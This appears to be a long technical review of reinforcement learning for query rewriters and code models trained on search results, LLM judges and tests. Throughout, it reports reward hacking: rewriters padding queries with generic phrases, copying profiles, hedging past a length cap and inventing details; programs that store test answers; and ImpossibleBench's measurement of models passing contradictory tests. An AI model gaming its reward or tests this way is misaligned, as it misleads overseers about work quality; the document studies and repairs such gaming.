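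In *Ask Optimal Questions*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2024) prompted a large language model for many different rewrites of questions from 12,000 conversations and measured how well a retriever performed with each of 410,000 rewrites. They then used the results to train a smaller model, RetPO, with fine-tuning and DPO.

*Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes BEQUE, a system that rewrites unusual queries on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A shopper who types "self-building blind box", for example, finds few products because most sellers write "DIY". BEQUE generates several rewrites of a query, runs them through an offline simulation of Taobao's search, and ranks them by the products they retrieve. The scores include relevance and "increment", which need to be balanced because a rewrite should bring in more products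 without straying from the original query. Training then raises the probability of the better rewrites.

In live tests, BEQUE increased the value of sales, the number of transactions and the number of visitors for unusual queries, and Taobao has used it since October 2023. Peng and colleagues argue that the search system gives more accurate feedback than human annotators. They still used annotators during fine-tuning to judge rewrites, write their own and explain their reasoning. The shop measures success by sales, which include purchases by shoppers who bought the wrong thing.

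The most direct approach is to use a retrieval metric as the reward in reinforcement learning. ConvSearch-R1 does this with rank, and Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, do it with several metrics. All six systems use some human input:

| System | Source of the score | Human input it still uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite-Retrieve-Read (Ma and colleagues) | Correctness of the final answer | Reference answers |
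| RaFe (Mao and colleagues) | A reranker's view of the results | Questions, and any human labels behind the reranker |
| RetPO (Yoon and colleagues) | Retrieval performance of sampled rewrites | Labels for the right passages |
| BEQUE (Peng and colleagues) | Products retrieved by an offline copy of the search system | Annotators' verdicts and rewrites, and shoppers' logged behaviour |
| DeepRetrieval (Jiang and colleagues) | Retrieval metrics, or the result of a database query | Labelled documents or reference answers |
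| ConvSearch-R1 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues) | Rank of the labelled passage | Labels for the right passages |

Some developers have tried to do without passage labels. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (2024) rewards a rewrite for making the conversation's known answer more probable, so it still needs answers, as well as 10% of the available human rewrites. *References Indeed Matter?* (2025) trains on stand-in passages instead of labelled ones. It sets DPO's $\beta$ to 0.5 to avoid overfitting to the initial stand-ins. This keeps the model closer to its starting point than the 0.1 used for the paper's own version of RetPO.

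### DeepRetrieval on PubMed

Jiang and colleagues trained DeepRetrieval's main model with PPO on two GPUs, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. In the best-known test, the model searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each request has fields for the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with, and the outcome of interest. The model reasons about the request, writes a query with operators such as AND and OR, and sends it to PubMed's live search engine.

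The correct documents are the studies cited in a published systematic review of the same question. There were 12,801 requests for training and 4,217 for testing. The reward depends on recall, here the share of those studies that appear in the first 3,000 results:

| Recall | Reward |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 5.0 |
| 50% to under 70% | 4.0 |
| 40% to under 50% | 3.0 |
| 30% to under 40% | 1.0 |
| 10% to under 30% | 0.5 |
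| 5% to under 10% | 0.1 |
| Under 5% | −3.5 |

A separate reward covers the output format. The recall reward rises in uneven steps. Reaching 5% recall earns 3.6 points, which strongly encourages a model early in training to find anything at all, while going from 70% to 100% earns nothing more. The reward also doesn't depend on how many irrelevant papers the search returns. That suits someone writing a systematic review, who expects to screen thousands of papers, but it is little help to a doctor who will read only the first ten.

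Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials. These are the average recalls, with the general-purpose models reasoning before they wrote a query:

| Who wrote the query | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original request) | 10.36% | 18.01% |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.59% | 6.09% |
| GPT-4o | 17.59% | 16.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.94% | 18.33% |
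| LEADS, the previous best | 24.68% | 32.11% |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.07% | 63.18% |

The comparison with the original request exaggerates the rewriter's advantage, because few people would search PubMed by pasting in four fields of prose and trying nothing else. The comparison with LEADS is more informative. LEADS has seven billion parameters and was fine-tuned on example queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. DeepRetrieval has less than half as many parameters and was trained without example queries, yet its PubMed recall was 40 percentage points higher. The reasoning step also helped. Without it, recall fell to 51.90% and the model began writing long queries that repeated the same terms.

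Gains were smaller when the retriever was already good. With BM25, the nDCG@10 score on the fact-checking dataset FEVER rose from 44.2 to 66.4. With BGE, a retriever that compares vectors, it rose only from 82.5 to 84.1, and on HotpotQA from 70.0 to 70.1. BGE's developers had trained it on data from both datasets, which left little room for improvement. Sometimes it is best to leave the query unchanged. When given a question about which of two people was older, GPT-4o expanded it, and the search no longer found either relevant document. DeepRetrieval kept the original wording, and the search found both.

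On trivia questions, the model often included a guess at the answer in its query. Jiang and colleagues found such guesses in about 42% of its TriviaQA queries, although an appendix gives a higher figure, and removing them reduced performance considerably. A correct guess leads to a supporting document, but a wrong one directs the search toward documents that support the mistake, and the person may never know that the query contained a guess.

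These results date from early 2025. Much stronger general-purpose models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepRetrieval's lead over simple prompting may be smaller today. Later systems mostly keep the method and change the task or the reward. Within months, ConvSearch-R1 extended it to conversations. By October 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) listed DeepRetrieval as an example of a category, alongside WebThinker, which also trains for correct answers and efficient tool use. STORM, QReason and CoRe continued this line of work in 2026.

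### Why search results can beat human rewrites

People who write example rewrites can't easily tell what a retriever responds to, so they aim for a question that another person would understand.

The cost shows in ConvSearch-R1's comparison, where the methods that learned only from human rewrites did worst of all the trained methods. The comparison used QReCC, a set of conversations that includes human rewrites of the questions. These are some of the results with BM25, all out of 100:

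| Query | MRR@3 | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as typed | 6.5 | 11.1 | 21.5 |
| T5QR, trained on human rewrites | 33.4 | 53.8 | 86.1 |
| CONQRR, trained with retrieval feedback | 38.3 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Human rewrite | 39.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 |
| ConvSearch-R1 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 56.5 | 76.3 | 88.1 |

ConvSearch-R1 put the right passage near the top much more often than the human rewrites did. The human rewrites score only 39.8, so training a model to imitate them better wouldn't close the gap.

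Model size explains some of the difference between the trained systems. T5QR dates from 2020 and uses a much smaller model than ConvSearch-R1. CONQRR is a fairer comparison for T5QR because both build on the T5 family, and in that comparison retrieval feedback added about five points of MRR@3. But ConvSearch-R1 raised its starting model's score from 27.3 to 56.5 without any human rewrites, so the feedback clearly has a large effect.

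Human rewrites beat every trained system in the last column, putting the right passage somewhere in the top 100 results 98.5% of the time. That score may be so high partly because of how the dataset's builders found the passages. Taken at face value, it means that human rewrites almost always retrieved the right passage, even when they didn't get it to the top. A system with a strong reranker that reads 100 results might therefore do better with human rewrites. The advantage is specific to BM25. With ANCE, a vector-based retriever, human rewrites scored 78.1 and ConvSearch-R1 scored 81.6.

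The comparison with people is also limited by their task, since QReCC's human rewrites restate a question so that it makes sense outside its conversation. A medical librarian who could see PubMed's results and revise the query would be a much stronger baseline, but neither ConvSearch-R1 nor DeepRetrieval includes one. The findings support training on search results over training on human rewrites, at least when the aim is to get a known passage to the top. They don't show that a retriever can replace human judgement about which passage should rank first.

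### What a labelled passage leaves out

Query rewriters trained on search results can still depend on human judgement about which documents are relevant, even when people don't write the queries. Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe their method as free of external supervision. The rewrites are unsupervised, but every reward depends on a labelled passage, and the researchers removed any question that lacked one. DeepRetrieval similarly depends on which studies experts chose for systematic reviews.

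That choice is fairly safe when the request is clear, as most of the test requests are. DeepRetrieval's PubMed requests state the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. One of Ma and colleagues' test sets, AmbigNQ, consists of ambiguous questions with constraints added to give each a specific meaning. So a rewriter can score well on these tests without working out what a vague request meant.

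The bass query shows how a single label can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose 70% of the people who type it have a fish and 30% have a guitar. One rewrite mentions only fish, which puts the fish guide first and leaves the guitar guide out of the top 100. Another covers both meanings and puts both guides at about rank 4. If the fish guide is the only correct label, the fish rewrite earns 2 under ConvSearch-R1's reward and the mixed one earns about 1.67, so training favours the fish rewrite. If each searcher's actual need set the label, the fish rewrite would average 1.4 and the mixed one would still earn about 1.67.

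With the single label, the fish rewrite would also have perfect recall on the test set, even though it would fail three in ten searchers. Logs of what people chose, like those used in CoRe, come closer to labelling what each searcher needed.

Labels also reflect the habits of whoever made them. One PubMed request was about desmopressin, a drug that can reduce bleeding, for patients having surgery. DeepRetrieval added "Randomized Controlled Trial" to the query, which the request didn't mention. Systematic reviews of treatments often include only randomised trials, so adding the term probably raises recall on labels that come from such reviews. But a pharmacist who sent the same request to find case reports of side effects would miss those reports.

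The reward doesn't depend on whether the query is true, either. In a ConvSearch-R1 example, a user asks about Wallis Simpson's first marriage, then asks whether the couple stayed together. Early in training, the rewrite was only a question about whether they divorced, and the labelled passage didn't rank in the top 100. The final model wrote a long paragraph, and the passage ranked first. In that paragraph, the couple separated in 1925 but didn't marry until 1928, the same year they divorced. The prompt included an instruction to keep the question's original meaning, but the reward covered only rank and format.

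The researchers present this as a success, and for retrieval it is one. The invented details do no harm as long as only the retriever uses them. A builder should keep them from going further, for example by giving the model that writes the answer the person's original question instead of the rewrite.

### Using a rewriter with a different retriever

Neither DeepRetrieval nor ConvSearch-R1 reports what happens when a rewriter trained on one retriever is used with another. Jiang and colleagues call their framework "retriever-agnostic", but they show only that the same training recipe works with several retrievers. They use different instructions for each type of retriever, asking for AND and OR operators with BM25 and for an expanded natural-language query with vector-based retrievers.

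A rewriter trained with one retriever may work poorly with another. On FEVER, GPT-4o's rewrites without a reasoning step raised BM25's score from 44.2 to 59.1 but lowered BGE's from 82.5 to 72.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewrites can hurt BGE, even when they add information, because they differ from the kind of query it was built on. GPT-4o wasn't trained with either retriever, so this result doesn't test transfer directly, but a rewriter trained for thousands of updates with BM25 would probably fit BGE even less well.

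The closest evidence comes from tests that changed the questions but kept the retriever. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version of ConvSearch-R1 on QReCC and tested it on TopiOCQA, its MRR@3 with BM25 was 27.6, against 37.8 for a model trained on TopiOCQA. With ANCE the figures were 36.8 and 50.5. The model trained on QReCC scored about a quarter lower with both retrievers, but still far higher than searching with the question as the user typed it. So the rewriters learn something general about turning conversation into queries, though it is unknown how much of it would carry over to a new retriever.

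*AdaCQR* (2024) trains one rewriter to suit both a word-matching and a vector-based retriever. On TopiOCQA it scored 28.3 with BM25 and 38.5 with ANCE, compared with 37.8 and 50.5 for ConvSearch-R1. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to training for two retrievers.

Builders should retest the rewriter after they replace the retriever or their search provider updates it. The minimum test is to run the old rewrites and the unmodified queries through the new retriever on the same labelled set. If the unmodified queries perform as well as the rewrites, the system is better off without the rewriter until someone retrains it.

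## How query rewriters game their scores

A query rewriter can raise its training score while its searches get worse. In 2026, teams working on image search, job search and short-video search each described a case in detail.

### Generic words in image search

CLIP is a widely used model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, so a search engine can find pictures by comparing their vectors with the query's. It does badly on queries unlike the captions it was trained on, such as Chinese text or long encyclopedia passages. Retraining CLIP would mean recomputing the vectors for the engine's whole collection. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) left CLIP unchanged and trained a small language model to rewrite the queries.

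Each training query came with one target image. Training rewarded the rewriter for the similarity between its rewrite's vector and the target's, because the engine ranks results by similarity. Average similarity rose throughout training, but Recall@1, the share of queries for which the target ranked first, fell sharply. The rewrites had filled up with phrases that suit almost any photograph, such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood".

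To see why similarity paid for these phrases, write an image's vector as $z=\mu+\tilde z$, where $\mu$ is the average over the collection and $\tilde z$ is what sets this image apart. The similarity to a query vector $q$ is then

$$q^\top z = q^\top\mu + q^\top\tilde z$$

Generic words raise $q^\top\mu$, which is the same for every image. But the target $z^+$ outranks another image $z^-$ only if

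$$q^\top(\tilde z^+-\tilde z^-)>0$$

A query's similarity to the average image adds the same amount to every image's score, so raising it doesn't improve the ranking. It can even make the ranking worse, because CLIP scales every vector to length one, and a query vector that points more towards the average image has a smaller component for the details that distinguish images.

The repair was to reward the target's rank instead:

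$$R = 1-\frac{2(r-1)}{N-1}$$

Here $r$ is the target's rank among $N$ images. First place earns 1 and last place earns −1.

Suppose a collection has five photos, and the target shows a boy flying a red kite on a beach. Two rewrites might produce these (invented) similarities:

| Photo | "boy flying a red kite on a beach" | "boy with kite, real-world environment, atmosphere and mood" |
|---|---|---|
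| Target | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Girl with a kite in a park | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Empty beach | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Boy on a bicycle | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Street market | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The padded rewrite gets a higher similarity reward than the specific one, 0.34 to 0.31. The rank reward is 1 for the specific rewrite and 0.5 for the padded one, because padding drops the target to second place. If these two rewrites were the whole GRPO group, the similarity reward would give the padded one an advantage of +1 and the specific one −1, and the rank reward would reverse the signs. If the padding had raised all five similarities equally and changed nothing else, the rewrites would have tied on rank, and training on the rank reward would not have reinforced the padding.

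With the rank reward, recall improved steadily during training. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues tested the trained rewriter on five datasets with three versions of CLIP. For each version, its queries put the target first at least 4.5 percentage points more often, on average, than an untrained model's. It also beat much larger models that had no retrieval feedback. On a set of long Wikipedia queries, its Recall@1 was 43.7%, compared with 38.4% for GPT-5.4. Its rewrites for that set averaged 45 words, half the length of the untrained model's. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because prompting the untrained model for very short rewrites gave a Recall@1 of only 34.8%.

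*Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same choice for a model that rewrites documents instead of queries. A reward based on ranking worked better than a similarity reward, which "lacks the context of other documents in the index".

The linear formula seems poorly suited to large collections, though. One of the training sets has 29,783 images, and if all of them are candidates, moving the target from tenth place to first adds only 0.0006 to the reward. GRPO's rescaling can magnify that difference, but not if one rewrite in the group ranks the target very low. For ranks of 1, 10, 20 and 5,000, the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, so the update hardly distinguishes first place from twentieth. ConvSearch-R1's reward avoids this by reserving half its range for the top ten ranks.

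The researchers also checked 100 rewrites by hand and found that failures, such as endlessly repeated hashtags or a mixture of Chinese and English, fell from 14% with the untrained rewriter to 3% with the final one. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the similarity reward's damage the rank reward prevents. The researchers argue that retrieval feedback strictly checks whether a rewrite is faithful, because invented details lower the target's rank. But a ConvSearch-R1 rewrite with an invented marriage date still retrieved the target in first place. The rank reward penalises a false detail only when the detail hurts retrieval, and it can't be computed without a known target.

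### Copied profiles in job search

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for suggesting job searches to LinkedIn members. The model reads a member's profile and writes a query of a few words. The paper calls a good query "portable", meaning that it keeps the member's transferable qualifications and drops details specific to that member. For a nurse whose profile begins "Staff Nurse, Ward 7, St Anne's Hospital, 2019–2023", a portable query might be "paediatric nurse". The hospital's name and the dates would mostly match the nurse's own past.

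An LLM judge with eight billion parameters read the profile and the query and graded the query from 1 to 5, without using a search engine. The developers rescaled the grades to run from −1 to 1. The rubric covered understanding of the member, the role and seniority, location, portability and brevity.

An earlier rubric had no penalty for copying, and the model trained on it copied heavily. Its queries averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the other models. The newer rubric explicitly penalised copying, but GRPO produced a slightly worse model than the one it started from. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the judge still occasionally gave copied text high grades.

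Their repair was a simple program that runs before the judge. If a query contains six consecutive words from the profile, or a date range lifted from it, the program sets the reward to −1 and skips the judge. These are the main results, with the held-out judge being a larger model from a different family that played no part in training:

| Training | Held-out judge | Training judge | Mean query length (characters) |
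|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (starting point) | 0.595 | 0.282 | 14.1 |
| GRPO with the copying rule | 0.706 | 0.548 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.702 | 0.524 | 16.7 |
| RLOO | 0.688 | 0.525 | 17.2 |
| PPO | 0.612 | 0.389 | 18.3 |
| GRPO without the rule | 0.559 | 0.374 | 17.1 |
| GRPO with the earlier rubric | −0.646 | −0.815 | 105.9 |

Liu and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.03 on the held-out judge as ties. This rule added 0.147 to GRPO's score, more than any change of algorithm did. Without it, the average score on the training judge rose by 0.092 from the starting point while the average on the held-out judge fell by 0.036, so a team using only the training judge would have released a worse model thinking it had improved.

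It is less clear why the rule helped so much. Queries averaged 17 characters without the rule, and six English words rarely fit in that space, so the rule could have applied to only a small share of those queries. The paper doesn't report how often the rule applied. It also reports no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same recipe could differ by more than the 0.03 margin, which only accounts for chance in which profiles the judge graded.

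RLOO and REINFORCE++, two simpler reinforcement learning methods, did well without the rule. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide the result by the standard deviation, a step that can magnify small differences. For example, if a copied query is wrongly graded 4 and the other three outputs in its group are graded 3, GRPO gives it the same advantage as a 5 in a group with three 1s, while RLOO gives it a quarter of the advantage the 5 gets.

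*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the reward was noisy and finely graded. That fits LinkedIn's experience, but Liu and colleagues didn't try GRPO without the division, so their explanation is still a guess.

### How much the training judge overstated the gain

GRPO with the copying rule improved on the starting model by 0.265 according to the training judge and by 0.111 according to the held-out judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge inflated the improvement 2.4-fold.

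That figure reflects several differences at once. The held-out judge used another rubric, with a sixth criterion that penalises overly general queries and refusing to name a role when it is clear from the profile. It graded 1,000 profiles, while the training judge graded about 50,000. It also gave the starting model a much higher score, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains were 37% and 27%, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio also varies by method, and by the paper's own measure it is about 2.3 for REINFORCE++ and over 6 for PPO.

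Without the rule, the scores moved in opposite directions, which is stronger evidence of gaming than the size of the ratio. A judge that is always generous by the same amount would show the same improvement as a strict one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on this when it measures reward hacking by how far the training judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's during training.

Separating a judge's mistakes from a rubric's omissions requires the training judge and the judge that checks it to use the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to medical and science questions. The training judge marked each rubric item as met or not, and a panel of three stronger models marked the same items. On medical questions, the share of newly credited items that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during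 training when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger training judge.

A stronger judge didn't fix the rubric, however. Strong models grading with the rubric still preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. LinkedIn's earlier rubric probably had the same kind of problem. A more capable judge would have applied it more accurately, but the rubric would still not have penalised copying.

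Neither of LinkedIn's judges measured which jobs the queries retrieved. The researchers define a query as portable if it would retrieve jobs the member is qualified for, but they report no job searches or members' opinions in their evaluation.

### Longer rewrites in video search

*CoRe*, TikTok's weekly retrained rewriter, used a reward that already resisted generic filler. Its input is a query and the video that the person watched just before typing it. For each rewrite, the platform's relevance model scores videos that people clicked, videos that they saw and ignored, and five random ones. If $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$ are the averages for those groups, the reward was originally

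$$r_{\text{base}}=\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

with limits on extreme values. Suppose clicked videos average 0.40 and ignored ones 0.20. Padding that adds 0.1 to every score lowers the first factor from 1.82 to 1.56, so it costs the rewriter reward.

The rewriter could exploit the score by adding words that raised the clicked videos' relevance scores more than the ignored ones'. During a pilot deployment, it began adding clauses that named several things the person might have meant. Someone who watches a marathon clip and types "training plan" might have the query rewritten as "marathon training plan for beginners, half marathon, 10k, strength, diet". The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to videos that share words with the query. Clicked videos tended to cover more topics than ignored ones, so the extra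 words matched them more often. If the extra words raise the clicked average from 0.40 to 0.42 and leave the ignored average unchanged, the first factor rises from 1.82 to 1.93.

A second flaw hid part of the growth. The live system cuts rewrites off at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the relevance model scored the cut version. So a rewriter that would have continued for another hundred tokens got the same reward as one that stopped at 30.

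The first warning came from a monitor that tracked the text itself. Average length crept up from week to week, and the stop rate, which here means the share of rewrites that ran into the cap, rose sharply. The reward metrics were still improving. Engineers then inspected the rewriter's behaviour, worked out both mechanisms and changed the reward to

$$r=r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

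where $L$ is the length in tokens and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The length term discourages hedging, and the other term charges for truncation. The paper's body places this incident before the five months of weekly releases, although another passage dates the penalty to several months into continuous training.

The penalty takes only 2.9% of the reward from a rewrite that fills all 30 tokens and gets cut off, so the marathon hedge would still raise the score. Even so, the penalty can work, because training doesn't depend only on the size of the reward. The system samples 30 rewrites of each query and learns from pairs made of the best two and the worst two, so a small, consistent penalty can change which rewrites end up in those pairs.

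To test the penalty, the developers trained two candidates on the same week of data and evaluated them on the following week:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Stop rate | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Average score on clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Ratio of clicked to random scores | 11.38 | 11.83 |

The penalty clearly shortened the rewrites, though more than a third still hit the cap. The full reward rose 1.3%, but that metric includes the penalty, and a rough calculation from the stop rates suggests that smaller deductions explain nearly all of the increase. The higher score on clicked videos is more encouraging but also puzzling, because cutting the hedges should have lowered that score if hedging had been inflating it. The diagnosis may have been incomplete, or the shorter rewrites may have been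 better, and one week of data isn't enough to tell which.

### Deciding which version to release

TikTok's system makes the release decision automatically. Each week it trains a candidate from the deployed model and tests both on logs from the following week. The candidate must improve on three reward metrics, which are the full reward, the average score on clicked videos and the ratio of clicked to random scores. It must also stay within set limits on four stability metrics:

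- the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens, which shows whether the model's choices are becoming unusually narrow or scattered;
- surprisal, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its own tokens;
- mean length;
- the stop rate.

Over five months the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It held back one because its main reward fell and three only because of stability. Those three had flat reward metrics, and the problem didn't return in the next week's candidate. The paper reports no test of whether the three would have harmed searches, so the gate may have prevented harm or blocked them needlessly. The paper also doesn't give the limits, so another team would have to set its own.

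Comparing two models on the same logs makes the gate less sensitive to changes in the scoring program, such as TikTok's upgrade of its relevance model in early March, when the metrics jumped for a week and then settled. The reward metrics still reflect the relevance model's biases, so two models that exploit the same bias can score equally well.

The live system also limits the damage a bad rewrite can do by using it alongside the original query instead of replacing the query. The rewrite adds candidate videos to those the original query found, and ranking uses its relevance score along with the existing ones. If no rewrite is ready in time, the search runs without one.

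When the developers replaced the original signal in the final ranking stage, some engagement measures rose, but unsafe and badly irrelevant results became more common. In a separate test, they removed the filter that keeps the most sexual or sensitive videos out of the group of clicked videos used in the reward. The reward rose modestly, and so did the rate at which safety checks flagged content.

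The paper goes too far in claiming that adding the rewriter is, in the limit, never worse than leaving it out. A wrong rewrite can push a good video down, because the rewrite's score affects the ranking. Still, people changed their queries less often after each of the two launches, and human raters preferred the new results. The paper doesn't report how large these effects were.

### Which symptoms came first, and which repairs were specific

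Only CoRe's records show which signs of trouble appeared first. Length and the stop rate indicated a problem while the reward still looked healthy. Length also revealed the problem with LinkedIn's earlier rubric, and it is very easy to track. But tracking it would not have caught LinkedIn's later failure, in which queries were as short as those from successful runs and only the held-out judge revealed the decline. In GRAPE, recall fell as similarity rose, and anyone reading a few rewrites would have noticed the stock phrases.

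LinkedIn's copying rule is the narrowest fix, since it allows a query with five copied words, or one that keeps the employer's name but rearranges the rest. CoRe's length penalty wouldn't have stopped "atmosphere and mood", which takes only a few tokens. GRAPE's rank reward works against any wording that lifts all candidates together, but it wouldn't have stopped CoRe's hedging, because lifting clicked videos above ignored ones also improves their rank. All three exploits have an element of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the rewriter raised something that usually accompanies a good query without making the query better.

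A guard against one exploit can encourage another. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a rewriter for the investment company Vanguard and tested it on public trivia questions. To discourage drift, their retrieval reward included a factor for keeping the question's own words, and a rewrite that repeats the question exactly gets full marks on that factor. The trained rewriter found an answer in the top three passages for 71.94% of questions, compared with 71.91% for the questions as typed. A rewriter that had mostly learned to copy the question would be expected to produce a similar result, but the paper doesn't report whether this one had.

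Adding a rubric raised the figure to about 74%. To write it, the team asked experts to grade roughly 100 rewrites and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into criteria, such as whether a rewrite adds useful detail. Two judges that were not used in training or given the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, which makes it less likely that the rewriter had only learned to score well with its training judge.

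## Training code models on compilers, tests and proof checkers

Training a model on feedback from a program seems safer for code than for search. A reranker's score is an estimate, but a compiler either accepts code or rejects it, and most tests give the same result every time, so noise is a minor worry. It is harder to determine how reliably code that passes does what the person wanted.

A compiler checks only the form of the code, and tests check only the inputs that someone chose. A proof checker confirms, step by step, that a proof follows from its stated assumptions. Lean and Rocq, two languages for writing such proofs, each include one. A checked proof can cover every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. None of these checks shows that the property is the one the person had in mind.

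Suppose a volunteer at a small library asks a code model for a function that calculates late fees at 20 cents a day after three free days, up to €5. The volunteer doesn't mention that the library closes for two weeks every August and never charges for those days. A program that ignores the closure can compile, pass every test and come with a valid proof, and still overcharge people in August.

### An early reward for code

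*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes PPOCoder, which trains code models with PPO on a reward with four levels. A program gets +1 if it passes all its unit tests, −0.3 if it fails any of them, −0.6 if it stops with a runtime error and −1 if it doesn't compile. For tasks without tests, a program gets +1 if it compiles and −1 if it doesn't.

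Suppose the late-fee task comes with three tests. A book 2 days late costs nothing, one 10 days late costs 140 cents, and one 60 days late costs 500 cents. Five Python programs might then earn these rewards:

| Program | Reward with tests | Compile-only reward | Correct fees for 0 to 60 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the free days, the rate and the maximum | +1 | +1 | 61 of 61 |
| Stores the three tested answers and returns 0 for everything else | +1 | +1 | 6 of 61 |
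| Forgets the maximum | −0.3 | +1 | 29 of 61 |
| Uses a variable that doesn't exist | −0.6 | +1 | 0 of 61 |
| Has a bracket missing | −1 | −1 | 0 of 61 |

The program that stores answers gets the same reward as the correct one. The program that leaves out the maximum is right nearly five times as often as the one that stores answers, yet it gets a negative reward. If these five programs were a GRPO group, the correct program and the one that stores answers would each get an advantage of +1.18, and the one that leaves out the maximum would get −0.39. On a harder task, the model might never produce a correct program, and a program that stores answers could then be the only passing output for training to reinforce.

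The compile-only reward separates the missing bracket from everything else and does no more than that. Shojaee and colleagues wanted a richer signal, so they added two scores for similarity to a known correct program. One uses the abstract syntax tree, a tree-shaped outline of a program's structure:

$$R_{\text{ast}}=\frac{\text{Count}(AST_{\hat y}\cap AST_y)}{\text{Count}(AST_y)}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's program, $y$ is the known correct one, and the counts are of sub-trees. The other score compares how data moves between variables. The remaining term in the reward is a KL penalty.

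Partial credit helps early in training, when almost no programs pass, but it also rewards resemblance to the known program. Suppose both similarity scores run from 0 to 1. A near copy of the known program with one wrong number might score 0.95 on each, for a total of −0.3 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.6 before the KL penalty. A correct program with an unusual structure might score 0.2 on each, for a lower total of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

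Other early systems also tried to get more out of each test run. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. CodeRL (2022) trained a second network to predict whether a program would work, which gave feedback before the end of the program. RLTF (2023) used the content and location of error messages. StepCoder, covered in *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026), split long programs into a series of completion tasks and updated the model only on code that had run. These methods speed up learning, but they still reward wrong programs that pass the tests.

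### Tests that wrong programs pass

Ye and colleagues built training data from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. They had a language model alter correct solutions one line at a time, then labelled each altered line by running the tests. On some problems, solutions with an incorrect line still passed all three tests. The resulting labels would have taught a reward model that those lines were correct, so the researchers had a language model write more tests.

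The prompts, which follow an established MBPP format, also include the three tests below the problem description. A model trained this way can read the exact answers it needs to reproduce.

The usual measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Bruches and colleagues consider it unreliable and recommend also using mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many of the changed versions fail a test. For example, the three late-fee tests reach 100% coverage if the correct program has one line for free days, one for the maximum and one for fees in between. But all three would still pass if someone changed the program so that a book four days late was also free.

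Bruches and colleagues cite a large study at Meta, where engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests that a mutation-based system generated. Many of the accepted tests greatly improved the mutation score without raising line coverage.

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for each changed version of the program. Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the text alone, whether a new test would run, add coverage and catch more mutations. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. That seems good enough to filter candidate tests. Using the model's predictions as a training reward would replace an exact result with an estimate, which is also the problem when LLMs judge search queries.

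### How often models exploit the tests

Test gaming is hard to measure because a program that passes by a trick gets the same test results as one that solves the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests to contradict the written task, so that no program can pass honestly. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug fixes in larger projects. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original expected value and adds a second one that contradicts it.

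The researchers prompted each model to give the written task priority, to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore means the model broke the specification, and the ideal score is zero. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty change could pass, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

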